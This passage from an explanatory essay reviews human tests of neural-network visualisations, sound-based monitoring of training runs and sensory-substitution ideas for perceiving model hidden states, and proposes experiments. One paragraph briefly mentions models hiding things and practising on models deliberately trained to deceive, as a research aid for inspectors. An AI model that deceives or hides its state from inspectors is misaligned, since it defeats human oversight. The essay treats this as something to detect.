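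This took a great deal of work for one family of units, which the researchers chose partly because curves are easy to draw. Nobody could do the same by hand for thousands of features, and a controlled series of pictures is much harder to draw for a feature such as "wedding". Neuroscientists also generate images and test them. Shinkle (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used a model to generate images that should excite chosen brain regions, then showed them to people in a brain scanner to check the model's predictions.

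### What newer experiments have found

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the reference photographs that most excited the unit with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, presumably because they could still use the least exciting photographs to rule out one of the two answers.

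In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. But ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room to improve. Informative photographs removed about 57 percent of the baseline errors for both networks, so a tie is an equally good reading. Either way, the original scores can't support fine comparisons between networks.

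Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks with no second answer to rule out. In both, participants saw a generated picture of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that excited it, and heatmaps showing where. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. A click on a spot of average activation scored 50 and a click on the peak scored 100. The results come from 377 participants and six networks:

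| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

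The four general-purpose networks at the bottom of the table did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. DINOv2 would have ranked first if participants had only been asked whether they understood the pictures.

Features that were active in a small, well-defined area were easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a network's ability is unrelated to how interpretable it is, but six networks are too few to show that. Some of the correlations were strongly negative, down to −0.77, but not statistically significant. Because all participants saw the generated picture together with photographs and heatmaps, the experiment can't show how much the generated picture contributed.

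Automatic scores can't yet safely replace experiments with people, though they would be much cheaper. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common scores for sparse autoencoders on image networks. For one score, a language model reads captions of image patches, names a feature, and then predicts the feature's activations from that name. The other scores didn't correlate with this one or with each other.

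### How to test sounds or vibrations in the same way

An experimenter could adapt the covered-patch task to a language model. Listeners would read two versions of a question, each with a different word removed, and hear the hidden states from a middle layer for each. They would then say which removal changed the model's final answer more. Software can calculate the correct choice, and guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

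One group should see only the text, as a counterpart to the group without reference images. Another should see the same numbers as a simple bar chart, since this obvious alternative may work better, as photographs did. A third should hear sounds from unrelated questions. If this group does better than the text-only group, something other than the activations must be helping.

Colin and colleagues' clicking task could be adapted to touch. The wearer would feel a sentence as a pattern of vibrations on the forearm, one word at a time, and press a button when a particular feature seems strongest. The score would depend on the feature's actual activation at that moment. The experimenter should choose features at random from those that affect the model's output, include moderate activations as well as extreme ones, and record confidence separately from accuracy.

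A test of a sound code would need to add practice to this template, because nobody can interpret an unfamiliar code without it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel barred people from taking part twice so that practice wouldn't affect the results, but they used photographs, which make sense at first sight. Listeners would need several training sessions and then a test on new sentences. The comparison groups would need equally long practice with the text or the chart.

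The experiment would also have to be large. Generated pictures raised accuracy in the covered-patch task from 60 to 67 percent. An experimenter needs about 740 answers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, and more if answers from the same person tend to be alike. The covered-patch experiment had 900 answers in each group, while the seven novices who listened to skin lesions gave 147 in each block.

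## Can sound or a live display warn someone watching a model train?

People can notice that a machine has started to sound wrong without knowing why. That is often all someone training a neural network needs, because a run can last from minutes to months and they have other work to do. Monitoring a run is much easier than reading hidden states by ear, and sound has worked fairly well for monitoring in other fields.

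Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The network processes a batch of examples, and a program measures the error, called the loss. The program then calculates the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each weight would change the loss. It uses the gradient to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate. If the learning rate is too high, the weights overshoot, the gradients grow, and the numbers can become too large for the computer to store, which ruins the run. Engineers usually spot these problems on charts, but only while they are looking at them.

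### What people notice by ear in other jobs

Alunno and Bientinesi (2026) recount in *Real-time, EDM-inspired sonification of the activity of a supercomputer* that some programmers in the middle of the twentieth century tuned AM radios to the interference from the processor to hear how a running program was progressing.

A Geiger counter clicks faster when it detects more radiation. *Radiation search and detection by ear and by eye* (Tzelgov and colleagues, 1987) compared radiation monitors that gave their readings by sound, on a visual display, or both. People detected radiation equally well with all three. In *Auditory Superiority*, a message to a mailing list, Fitch says the same work found hearing superior in a Geiger counter task, presumably in its other experiment, which was on searching. For detection alone, then, the advantage of sound is that it leaves the eyes free.

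Anaesthetists rely on sound to monitor patients in the operating theatre. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch falls when the oxygen level falls. The APSF's *Pulse-OX Tone Conveys Vital Information* describes the tone as an information signal rather than strictly an alarm, and as indispensable to modern practice.

Paterson, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of an enhanced pulse oximeter auditory display*, tested two versions of the oximeter's tone on 20 experienced anaesthetists in a simulator. The anaesthetists supervised a junior colleague, played by an actor, while dealing with paperwork and interruptions. With the standard tone and an alarm, they detected 73.2 percent of the moments when oxygen entered or left the target range, and took 27.4 seconds to detect them. The second version added tremolo (a rapid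 wavering) and a change of timbre to distinguish normal, low and critical oxygen. With this version, they detected every change, in 3.3 seconds.

The screens didn't show the oxygen figure, so the test doesn't compare listening with reading. The designers had also fixed the ranges in advance, which makes the better tone rather like a threshold alarm that sounds for as long as the problem lasts. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* reports that anaesthetists are much worse at judging the actual oxygen level by ear, which fits people's limited ability to name a tone heard on its own.

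Computer networks are a closer match for model training, because both produce many numbers at once and can go wrong in many ways. In *Hearing Attacks in Network Data*, Axon, Happa and colleagues (2019) played a note for each sampled packet of traffic. The instrument depended on the protocol, the pitch range depended on the type of address, and the note was dissonant if the address was not on a list of common ones. Thirty computer science and security researchers heard half a minute of normal traffic, then clicked whenever anything sounded abnormal. They caught 110 of 120 attacks without knowing what any attack sounded like, and all 120 after training.

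They also raised false alarms. Before they were trained, 39 percent of their clicks came when no attack was under way, and this fell to 15 percent afterwards. Many of the early false alarms were reactions to piano notes, which stood out but often represented harmless file transfers. Most of the missed attacks were losses of connection, which made the sound thin out towards silence, and some listeners thought the recording had ended. The sound of a model's training run would also stop if the run crashed.

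The result before training is the best evidence that listeners can notice a problem nobody has described to them. But the system had already done part of the detection by using a list of common addresses to turn unusual traffic into dissonance. The listeners also had nothing else to do, and the attacks came only about 20 seconds apart. Axon and colleagues left fatigue, multitasking and a comparison with automatic detectors to later work. An earlier review by some of the same researchers, *Reflecting on the Use of Sonification for Network Monitoring*, found that many such systems lacked sufficient validation and that security centres had hardly adopted them.

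### Continuous sound against alerts

*Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring* (Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma, 2016) compared continuous sound with the obvious alternative, automatic alerts, for people busy with another task. Eighteen participants solved arithmetic problems while looking after a simulated factory whose machines needed supplies and repairs. They did this with a visual display alone, with the display and sound alerts, and with the display and a continuous forest soundscape driven by events in the factory. They looked after the factory significantly better with the soundscape than in either of the other conditions.

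The 18 participants solved 131 problems on average with the display alone, 127 with alerts and 125 with the soundscape (*Supplementary Material Part A*, 2016). The differences were not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a loss of a few percent.

Continuous sound might work better than alarms, partly because it conveys a trend before anything crosses a limit and partly because people stop responding to alarms. *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring* (Watson, Russell and Sanderson, 2000) reports that anaesthetists actively responded to only 3.4 percent of audible alarms, though some of the others presumably needed no response. *Pulse Oximeter Alarms*, a commentary on a 1997 study, reports that only 5 percent of oximeter alarms in a children's intensive care unit in Boston indicated a clinically relevant fall in oxygen.

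Continuous sound has the opposite problem of playing even when nothing is wrong. In *Optimizing Aesthetics and Precision in Sonification for Peripheral Process-Monitoring*, Hermann, Hildebrandt and colleagues report that a similar soundscape was effective, but users did not rate its aesthetics highly. The team then designed a new one that gave up some function to be easier to live with.

### Listening to gradients

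Perone (2019), in *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*, made the best-known attempt for neural networks. He trained a small network with four layers to recognise handwritten digits. At every step, his program calculates the norm, or vector length, of each layer's gradient and plays a tone lasting a hundredth of a second at

$$f = 200 + 100 \times \lVert g \rVert \text{ hertz}$$

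The four layers play in order, and a short silence follows. Each step takes 0.06 seconds, so a clip of 200 steps lasts about 12 seconds.

With ordinary stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, the pitch rises slowly. At 1.0, it rises sharply as the gradients explode. With larger batches, also at 1.0, the gradients explode and then become "not a number", the code for an undefined result. VPanjeta repeated the experiment in *Audio based neural network debugging* and described the "not a number" stage as a low thumping that caused a minor headache. In VPanjeta's clip for a learning rate of 0.1, the gradients repeatedly grow and then settle.

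Perone also posted a clip for the Adam optimiser but didn't describe how it differs. The program plays the raw gradient, before Adam rescales it, so a listener can't hear the size of Adam's steps.

*Keras Callback for Auralization of Gradient Norms* adapts the idea to Keras, another programming library. Its developer tried all 96 combinations of two network types, three learning rates, four optimisers and four activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's summed input into its output). Changing the optimiser or the activation function gave the most interesting results, but the project page doesn't describe how the differences sounded.

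Perone's formula makes some failures far easier to hear than others:

| Gradient norm | Calculated frequency | What a listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 200.1 Hz | low tone |
| 0.1 | 210 Hz | low tone, less than a semitone higher |
| 1 | 300 Hz | clearly higher |
| 10 | 1,200 Hz | two octaves higher again |
| 440 | 44,200 Hz | 100 Hz, lower than all the others |

Gradients can also fail by shrinking until the network stops learning. A hundredfold drop in the gradient norm, from 0.1 to 0.001, lowers the pitch by less than a semitone, and a tone this short has only two cycles, so hardly anyone would notice. In the last row, the frequency is above 22,050 hertz, the highest that a recording at 44,100 samples a second can represent, so it comes out as a false lower tone that can make a very large explosion sound calm. Raising the pitch by the same musical interval each time the norm doubles,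 within a limited range, would fix both problems.

Neither program can warn anyone as published, because both produce a sound file only after the run. Neither comes with a listening test. VPanjeta concluded that nobody would choose sound over graphs to monitor training. But a blind engineer who commented on Perone's post already followed training with a screen reader that read out the numbers, not with graphs, and thought tones would give a better intuition for what was happening.

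### Scores, artworks and a pixel for every weight

*AIive* (Lyu, Li and Wang, 2021) displays a small facial-expression network in virtual reality as a floating cluster of glowing spheres. After each pass through the training data, the system tests the network on separate images and sets the pitch of a sine tone according to the network's accuracy. Users can listen to the loss instead, or hear accuracy in one ear and loss in the other. They can also pause training and drag a unit, which changes its weights, until the accuracy tone sounds high. Lyu and colleagues planned user studies but reported none.

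In *Noise through to twos and sevens* (2025), Pocquet trains a network to generate handwritten digits and uses its loss, its accuracy and measurements of the generated images to control the sounds and visuals of an artwork. One measurement is how similar the images are to one another, which is useful to monitor because such networks can suffer mode collapse, where they produce the same few images over and over. Pocquet deliberately includes runs that fail this way, but his aim is artistic and he reports no test of whether an audience can recognise the failure. *Losses, Dissonances, and Distortions* (Castro, 2021) turns losses and gradients into dissonance during a piano performance, and the pianist's playing also affects the training.

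The most detailed live display is *LLM Brainscan* (2026), made by Ben Swift at the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics. It shows a language model's roughly 30 million weights on a 33-million-pixel screen, with one pixel for each weight. Negative weights are blue, positive ones are orange, and larger weights are brighter. A strip along the bottom shows the text the model is writing, and visitors can speak into a microphone to add their words to its training data.

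According to Swift's description, the display shows things a loss curve doesn't, such as parts of the network learning at different speeds. The description includes no test with viewers. In the same description, the weights form visible bands within the first day and then change little, while the model's text improves all week from half-formed words to fluent prose. Someone watching only the weights would therefore miss most of the model's progress, and could presumably miss a decline as well. The method also doesn't scale, since a model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 84,000 of these screens.

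All of these projects present gradients, weights or scores instead of activations. *NeuroViz* (2026) comes closer by showing live formulas for how a small network's activations combine into its output, but reading formulas takes a person's full attention. The people who turned hidden states into sound mostly worked with models that had finished training.

### When an alarm is enough

A program can check for every failure in Perone's clips. It can test for "not a number" at each step, and sound an alarm when the gradient norm exceeds

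$$m + k s$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation over recent steps. The designer chooses $k$. If the norms follow a bell curve and the run makes one step a second, $k = 3$ gives about 117 false alarms a day, while $k = 5$ gives one every 40 days. Real norms may have more extremes than a bell curve, so an engineer would have to adjust $k$ on past runs. After that, the alarm reacts within one step and never gets tired.

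A moving average can hide a slow change because it follows the drift. Sonification can also hide a change when it rescales data against recent values. Alunno and Bientinesi turn the activity of a Swedish supercomputer into electronic dance music, with more drum hits when more processes are running. They divide each value by the highest in a window of recent values, which in their published recordings holds only eight values, or about two minutes of data. If the number of processes halves and stays there, the rhythm thins out, then returns to full density about two minutes later. A doubling from a steady level doesn't change the rhythm. Alunno and Bientinesi suggest a longer window for listeners who care about overall activity.

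A listener might notice a fault with a pattern that nobody thought to program an alarm for. Suppose a damaged file comes up every 50 steps and raises the gradient norm by two standard deviations. An alarm set at five standard deviations would not go off, but in Perone's clips the jump would recur every three seconds, and a listener might notice the beat. Software could also find it if someone programmed it to look for regular repetitions. More general anomaly detectors might find it without being told what to look for, so they would be a fairer comparison for the listener than a single threshold.

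If each step of a larger model takes ten seconds, the same beat repeats every eight minutes, too slowly for anyone to hear as a rhythm. An engineer could play back the night's training at high speed the next morning, but the warning would come hours late.

The listener's attention is also limited. The supercomputer's data come to 19 values a second, which Alunno and Bientinesi consider more than anyone can tell apart. They bring one group of processors to the foreground for about 30 seconds at a time. With ten groups and a passage for all of them together, about five minutes pass before the same group returns to the foreground. They chose dance music because people already listen to it for hours, but they report no test of whether anyone can monitor the machine this way.

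For model training, it makes sense to leave known faults to an alarm and make continuous sound optional for people who like it or can't use charts. A useful experiment would repeat the factory test with recordings of real training runs, including faults that the alarm's designers had never seen. If listeners didn't catch more of those unfamiliar faults than a general anomaly detector did, sighted engineers would have little reason to put up with the sound.

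## Could a person learn to sense a model's internal state directly?

With practice, a person might learn to understand a model's hidden states the way a reader understands print. This is far more ambitious than listening to a training run, where the listener only has to notice that the sound has changed. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, proposed the idea on the web forum LessWrong, in answer to a request dated 14 July 2022 for "wacky, risky" ways to make people more intelligent. The best evidence for it comes from sensory substitution, in which people learn to use one sense for information that normally comes through another.

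### Pope's "text sense"

Pope started from the scaling laws that Google's DeepMind published with its language model Chinchilla, which relate a model's size to the amount of text it should train on. By those laws, a network as large as the brain needs vastly more text than anyone can read in a lifetime, so Pope suspected that people think less well than they could for lack of training data. Reading more takes time, and listening to text read aloud by a computer loses the pictures and most of the mathematics. He preferred a third option:

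1. Collect perhaps 20 gigabytes of good text, images and mathematics on useful subjects.
2. Run it through the best available model that handles both text and images.
3. Turn the activations, or a shortened version of them, into sound, vibration or pictures.
4. Show the learner each text beside its encoding until the encoding makes sense without the text.

The encodings would seem like noise at first. Pope expected that with practice the learner would acquire a "text sense", and might also pick up some of the model's own abstractions, much as a small model can learn by imitating the internal values of a larger one. Interpretability was a possible by-product, since a person with a feeling for the model's representations might be able to tell what the model was doing.

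The by-product, inspecting a model's state, looks more achievable than the main aim of absorbing the text collection. Twenty gigabytes of plain text is about 3.3 billion words. Reading it at 240 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take 79 years, so the new sense would have to be about ten times faster than reading to get through the collection in eight years. Reading is already among the fastest known ways for people to take in information. Pope hoped that the model's processing would make each moment of input more valuable, which is possible, but nothing in the research on sensory substitution suggests a tenfold gain. An inspector doesn't need that speed and could replay a single hidden state as often as necessary.

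One commenter expected the scheme to fail because a network that starts from random weights probably represents concepts in its own way. Pope replied that one AI network can easily learn to use another's activations. DeepMind's Flamingo, for example, combines frozen layers from Chinchilla with new, trainable layers that handle images. He added that people can learn to do this too, at least to some extent, and pointed to the Eyeronman vest, which converts the three-dimensional layout of the surroundings into vibrations.

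A peculiar code can still be learnable, since children learn English words even though their sounds are mostly arbitrary. The commenter's point is stronger as a warning that practice with one network may be useless with the next. Pope's example of the vest is weaker than his example of Flamingo. The wearer of a vest already knows what a wall is and can touch it, so the vibrations are only new signals for familiar things, whereas a hidden state may represent properties for which the learner has no concept. But Flamingo's new layers could learn from far more examples than a person could study.

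A second objection was that the eyes are the fastest human sense, so the proposal amounts to drawing diagrams of high-dimensional data. Pope answered that the pictures would look like a random mishmash of colours and shapes, and that people would learn what they meant by seeing thousands of them next to their texts. In an ordinary diagram, the designer tries to make the pattern obvious, whereas Pope relied mostly on the learner's brain to find it. Another comment asked whether pictures from a smaller model would be quicker to learn, and it would be sensible to try that first.

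Pope's training method has a more serious problem as a way to train inspectors. It pairs each encoding with its text, which teaches the learner to recover text that an inspector can already read. Suppose a model has read a question and is about to answer it wrongly. A learner who recognises the question from the sound gets full credit, and has no reason to attend to whatever in the sound distinguishes a coming error from a correct answer. Training an inspector would require feedback on something the text doesn't reveal, such as the model's next answer.

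### Features as a spectrogram, weights as an image

Linus Lee, who writes as thesephist, proposed a display that depends less on whether practice can teach people to read it. In *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), he imagines a reader swiping in from the edge of a phone to reveal a coloured strip beside a story. Each column of the strip shows how strongly one feature, such as sentiment or narrative tension, appears in each line, and touching a column shows the feature's name. In his early notes, Lee describes the strip as a spectrogram of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, and compares splitting text into features with splitting sound into frequencies.

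In a spectrogram of speech, neighbouring rows are neighbouring frequencies, so a rising resonance of the voice draws a continuous curve that a learner can recognise. But autoencoder features come in an arbitrary order, so when a paragraph moves from rivers to boats, the activity may jump from feature 300 to feature 20,000 without drawing a curve. Sorting the features by similarity would help, but it would introduce the distortions of any flattened map. Lee calls dimensionality the main challenge, because people struggle to navigate more than three or four dimensions. He suggests inventing a notation, perhaps with an icon for each feature.

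Lee also wants readers to be able to turn up a feature and see how the text changes. In his example, he adds the feature "discussions about parenthood" to a sentence about how synthesizers and acoustic instruments produce music, and gets "A parent often produces music differently from their children." In his notes, he imagines a panel of physical dials for this. He means it as a writing tool, but it would also let a learner act on the model and perceive the result.

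*Thoughts on self-inspecting neural networks*, another LessWrong post, proposes exporting a network's parameters as an "image" and recording activations and training updates as differences from it. The author explained in the comments that the image was more of a metaphor for a large array of numbers. People might look at parts of it, but it is mainly meant for a second network, which would learn to predict how each example changes the first network and eventually answer questions such as where the first network stores a fact. The post also suggests a good check for any claimed insight, human or artificial, which is to use it to predict the network's output for a given input.

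### What people have learned through another sense

Paul Bach-y-Rita seated blind volunteers in a dental chair with 400 Teflon-tipped pins in its back. A camera's picture determined which pins pushed against the skin. Eagleman and Perrotta (2023) report in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* that the volunteers improved over days of practice, first telling horizontal lines from vertical and diagonal ones. More advanced users could distinguish simple objects and even faces. They did better once they could point the camera themselves, and they came to feel objects as being in front of them rather than on their backs. But according to *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired*, the skin of the back couldn't cope with the resolution, and outdoor scenes easily overloaded the user.

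The vOICe, which Peter Meijer introduced in 1992, turns pictures into sound by scanning them from left to right, with height as pitch and brightness as loudness. In *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012) trained nine blind adults for between 32.5 and 101 hours, usually in one two-hour lesson a week, then tested their acuity with a chart on which the letter E points in one of four directions. Their acuity ranged from 20/600 to 20/200, and five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. The median participant used roughly 4,500 of the 25,344 pixels in each picture.

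The participants, who had been blind from birth or early life, extracted an impressive amount of detail from sound. But each answer took about nine seconds on average and conveyed at most two bits. Nobody had asked them to hurry, so they might have been able to answer faster, but this performance is still far from the fluent sense Pope had in mind.

Codes for speech are a closer parallel to a language model's activations, because the learner has to decode a sequence of symbols into meaning. *Acquisition of 500 English Words through a TActile Phonemic Sleeve (TAPS)* (Tan, Reed and colleagues) describes a sleeve with 24 vibrators on the forearm and a distinct pattern for each of 39 English phonemes. In earlier work with the sleeve, people identified single phonemes with 86 percent accuracy within one to four hours. In this study, twenty participants learned to identify words from a vocabulary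 of 500, and averaged 71.9 percent correct after 4.5 to 8 hours. *Identification of Words and Phrases Through a Phonemic-Based Haptic Display* (Reed, Tan and colleagues, 2021) tested two-word phrases. Participants got both words right 75 percent of the time, at an effective 30 to 35 words a minute, about a seventh of the speed of reading.

*Speaking Haptically* (Fontana de Vargas, Marino and colleagues, 2021) is more directly relevant to learning a sense. After 4.2 hours of practice with 24 vibration patterns, participants could identify English words they had never trained on, so they had learned the code's parts and how to combine them rather than just memorising examples. They got 65 percent of the words in phrases right when they controlled the pause between words, and at most 59 percent when the pause was fixed.

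Some people have learned to read spectrograms of speech. Beth Greene, David Pisoni and Thomas Carrell reported in 1984 that after about 20 hours of training, eight beginners could identify 50 words from one speaker more than 95 percent of the time. The speech scientist Victor Zue studied spectrograms for more than 2,000 hours. When he labeled the speech sounds in utterances he had never seen, about 85 percent of his labels matched those of trained phoneticians who had listened to the utterances.

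| Code | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vibrations for 39 phonemes | 1 to 4 hours | 86% of phonemes |
| The same vibrations, 500 words | 4.5 to 8 hours | 72% of words |
| Vibrations for 24 phonemes, untrained words | 4.2 hours | 59% to 65% of words in phrases |
| Spectrograms of 50 words | about 20 hours | over 95% of words |
| Spectrograms of any speech | over 2,000 hours | about 85% of speech sounds |
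| Pictures as sound (The vOICe) | 32.5 to 101 hours | acuity of 20/600 to 20/200 |

The rows measure different skills, so they can't be used to rank the codes. Still, people learned a small set of symbols in hours, while open-ended use took Zue years. Learning a code by touch can also take a long time. The sighted adults in *Structural reorganization of the early visual cortex following Braille training* spent about 20 minutes a day for nine months, or some 90 hours, learning to read Braille by touch. The 2025 paper *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception* tested only phonemes because training people on whole words or sentences can take several months.

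Published averages can also leave out people who gave up. *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* describes training 29 blind people on the BrainPort, which draws a camera's picture on the tongue with weak electric currents. Twelve didn't complete the programme. Some had made no progress after 12 hours, and others lost interest, couldn't feel even the strongest current or couldn't keep the device in their mouths.

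The boldest claims for a new sense come from vibrating vests and wristbands. Eagleman and Perrotta, both affiliated with the wristband maker Neosensory, describe the company's wristband for deaf people, which has four motors, each driven by the loudness in a different frequency band. In one test, wearers felt one of 14 everyday sounds, such as a barking dog or a doorbell, and chose among three answers. Their scores rose with practice. After six months one wearer said, "I perceive the sound in my head." Users of a belt that always buzzes on the side facing north also reported that the buzzing turned into a feeling for where places were. These reports are the closest thing to Pope's "text sense", but they are a few people's descriptions of private experience.

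*Cross-Modal Sensory Boosting to Improve High-Frequency Hearing Loss* describes a later version of the wristband that does more processing in software. A program detects particular phonemes and assigns each one its own motor. The motors therefore signal a few named events instead of raw frequencies, much as a display might show sparse autoencoder features instead of raw coordinates.

### Letting a network invent the code

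A person designed the code in all these cases, but *Deep Sensory Substitution* trained a network to generate one. The method, which produced the clips for the paper's face-sorting test, is useful for thinking about hidden states because it turns activation vectors into sound with the aim of making similar vectors sound similar.

The face-recognition network represents each photograph as a vector $h$ of 128 numbers. A second network, the generator, turns each vector into a sound $s$ lasting about a second. During training, a third network tries to tell these sounds from real recordings of speech, which pushes the generator to sound like a voice. For each pair of faces, training also penalises the mismatch

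$$\left| \frac{d(h_i, h_j)}{\bar d_h} - \frac{d(s_i, s_j)}{\bar d_s} \right|$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors or two sounds, and $\bar d$ is the average distance in the batch. Suppose three faces lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another. Dividing by the average of 2 gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Sounds at distances of 10, 20 and 30 give the same three ratios, so the penalty is zero. If the last two distances were the other way round, two of the three pairs would each have a mismatch of 0.5.

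The researchers measured the distance between sounds in two ways, one based on the raw waveform and one that imitates human hearing. With both measures, the correlation between the distances in the two spaces was 0.993 on faces the generator hadn't trained on. Listeners recovered less of this structure. Fifteen people heard sounds from the two versions and sorted 67 percent of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 33 percent. Another six heard sounds from a generator trained without the distance penalty and sorted 57 percent correctly. With so few listeners, chance could easily produce a gap of ten points, so the test shows that people could hear the grouping but is weak evidence that the penalty helped.

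The sounds resembled garbled, noisy speech. As the researchers increased the weight of the distance penalty, the voice became a noisy chorus and then plain noise. They found the noise samples hard to tell apart, so a mathematically faithful code can be hard to use by ear.

The listeners had no practice, but Viktor Tóth trained himself to use a wearable system that he described in 2019. It extracted the outline of a hand from a camera picture, passed it through a network that describes an image as a series of feature vectors, and turned the series into sound. According to *Deep Sensory Substitution*, he learned to recognise 15 hand postures more often than chance would predict. He therefore learned a code based on a network's internal features, but he was the only learner and had designed the system himself. The test also measured only how well he recognised his hand's posture, not whether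 he could tell anything about the network.

### What activations would offer a learner

Successful learners could usually sense the effects of their own actions. Bach-y-Rita's volunteers improved when they controlled the camera, and *Length and orientation constancy learning in 2-dimensions with auditory sensory substitution* stresses the importance of self-initiated movement for users of The vOICe. A language model is well suited to this kind of learning because the learner can change one word of a prompt, hear how the hidden state changes and read the new answer, then put the word back and try another. With Lee's dials, the learner could also change the hidden state directly. Playing back recorded activations would not give the learner this control.

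Learners also had a known right answer. *A comparative study of phoneme and word based learning of English words* notes that research on perceptual learning has established that immediate correction helps, and sighted people learning Braille by touch benefited from also seeing the dots on a screen. This supports Pope's plan to show text and encoding together. Software can supply a right answer for many questions about a model, such as which token comes next or how active a named feature is. It often can't for the questions that matter most in safety work, such as whether a model is hiding something. A learner could practise on models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, but the signs of that deception may be absent when deception arises without such training.

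A learner who receives a model's text and the encoding of its activations together may still perceive them as separate. *Why Early Tactile Speech Aids May Have Failed* suggests that those devices disappointed because people didn't perceptually combine the vibrations with the sounds they heard. A learner with the same problem would have to interpret each signal deliberately, which is slow and leaves little attention for anything else.

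Speech codes have another advantage over Pope's proposal because English has only about 40 phonemes, which arrive one after another and combine to form every word. Sparse autoencoder features are a language model's nearest equivalent, but there may be 32,768 of them, with a hundred active at once. If people could learn features as fast as they learned the vibrating phonemes, a full set would take between 840 and 3,400 hours. That is comparable to Zue's apprenticeship, and it optimistically assumes that the last thousand features are as easy to tell apart as the first forty. Learning a few dozen features is much more realistic, but the learner would then be monitoring features that somebody had already found and named.

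The Tadoma method gives some hope that a person could learn to sense a model's state through the skin. A deaf and blind person places a hand on a speaker's face and neck and feels the lips, the breath and the vibration of the voice. Eagleman and Perrotta report that thousands of children learned to understand speech this way, almost as well as hearing people do. In *Haptic Communication of Language*, Reed, Tan and Jones (2023) judge tactile devices against the proficiency of people skilled in natural methods such as Tadoma. Tadoma users had a rich signal, responses from the speaker and a strong need to communicate. Someone inspecting a model part-time would have less of all three.

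### When the model is replaced

A hidden state keeps its meaning only while the model's weights stay the same, whereas the rules behind The vOICe and the phoneme sleeve never have to change. Training on The vOICe averaged 73 hours, which is about eight months at two hours a week, and a developer may well have replaced the model by then. As with McCann's separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, the old skill might be useless on the new model unless someone fitted a rotation between the two.

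Retraining a generator like the one for faces could assign different sounds to the same vectors, because its penalty determines only how far apart the sounds are. If three vectors are equally far apart, swapping their sounds leaves the penalty unchanged, so "France" could get the sound that used to belong to "Tuesday". The designer could prevent this by adding a second penalty for changing the sound of a familiar text.

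Another solution is to stop playing coordinates and play similarities instead. The designer picks a dozen reference sentences, gives each its own note, and sets the note's loudness by the cosine of the angle between the current hidden state and the hidden state for that sentence:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

For the vectors $v$ and $w$ from the earlier rotation example, the cosine is 0.38 both before and after the rotation. The method also works between models whose hidden states have different lengths, because each model's vectors are compared only with its own vectors for the reference sentences. Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed these relative representations in 2022 to connect separately trained networks. They partly answer the commenter who thought each network's code was too peculiar to share. However, two models can still differ in which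 sentences they represent as similar, and a dozen similarities leave out most of the vector.

The spectrogram readers' results suggest that a skill learned on one source may only partly transfer to another. Beginners who had learned 50 words from one speaker got 91 percent right when they saw spectrograms of new recordings of the same person. They got 76 percent right with a different man or a woman, and 48 percent with a synthetic voice. Switching to a new version of a familiar model might be like switching to another speaker, while switching to a different company's model could be more like switching to the synthetic voice. It could also be harder than that, since the voices were at least all saying the same words.

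### An experiment that would settle the first question

A small open model with frozen weights is enough for a first test. The experimenter gives it general-knowledge questions, about half of which it gets wrong, and records the hidden state from a middle layer at the end of each question. A fixed rule reduces this state to eight numbers, which set the strength of eight vibrators on the participant's forearm. The participant reads the question, feels the pattern and predicts whether the model will answer correctly.

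Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should train a simple classifier on the text and the same eight numbers. If the numbers don't improve its predictions on new questions, the encoding has probably discarded the useful information, and weeks of practice would be wasted.

The participants would then practise for ten one-hour sessions and learn the right answer after every prediction. There would be four groups:

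- The first group can reword any question, feel the new pattern and see the model's new answer.
- The second group receives the same questions and patterns as the first, in the same order, but doesn't choose the changes.
- The third group can reword questions, but the patterns come from unrelated ones.
- The fourth group can reword questions too, and sees the eight numbers as a bar chart.

The unrelated patterns and the bar chart serve the same purpose as in the listening test adapted from the covered-patch task. People in the third group can improve only by learning which kinds of questions the model gets wrong. Comparing the first two groups would show whether acting on the model helps.

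The final test needs questions that nobody has practised. In *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, people learned to read words spelled with pictures of houses and were tested separately on old words, new words and pronounceable non-words. Similarly, this test could mix 100 familiar questions with 200 new ones on subjects absent from the training. Participants who did well only on the familiar questions would have memorised patterns without learning the code.

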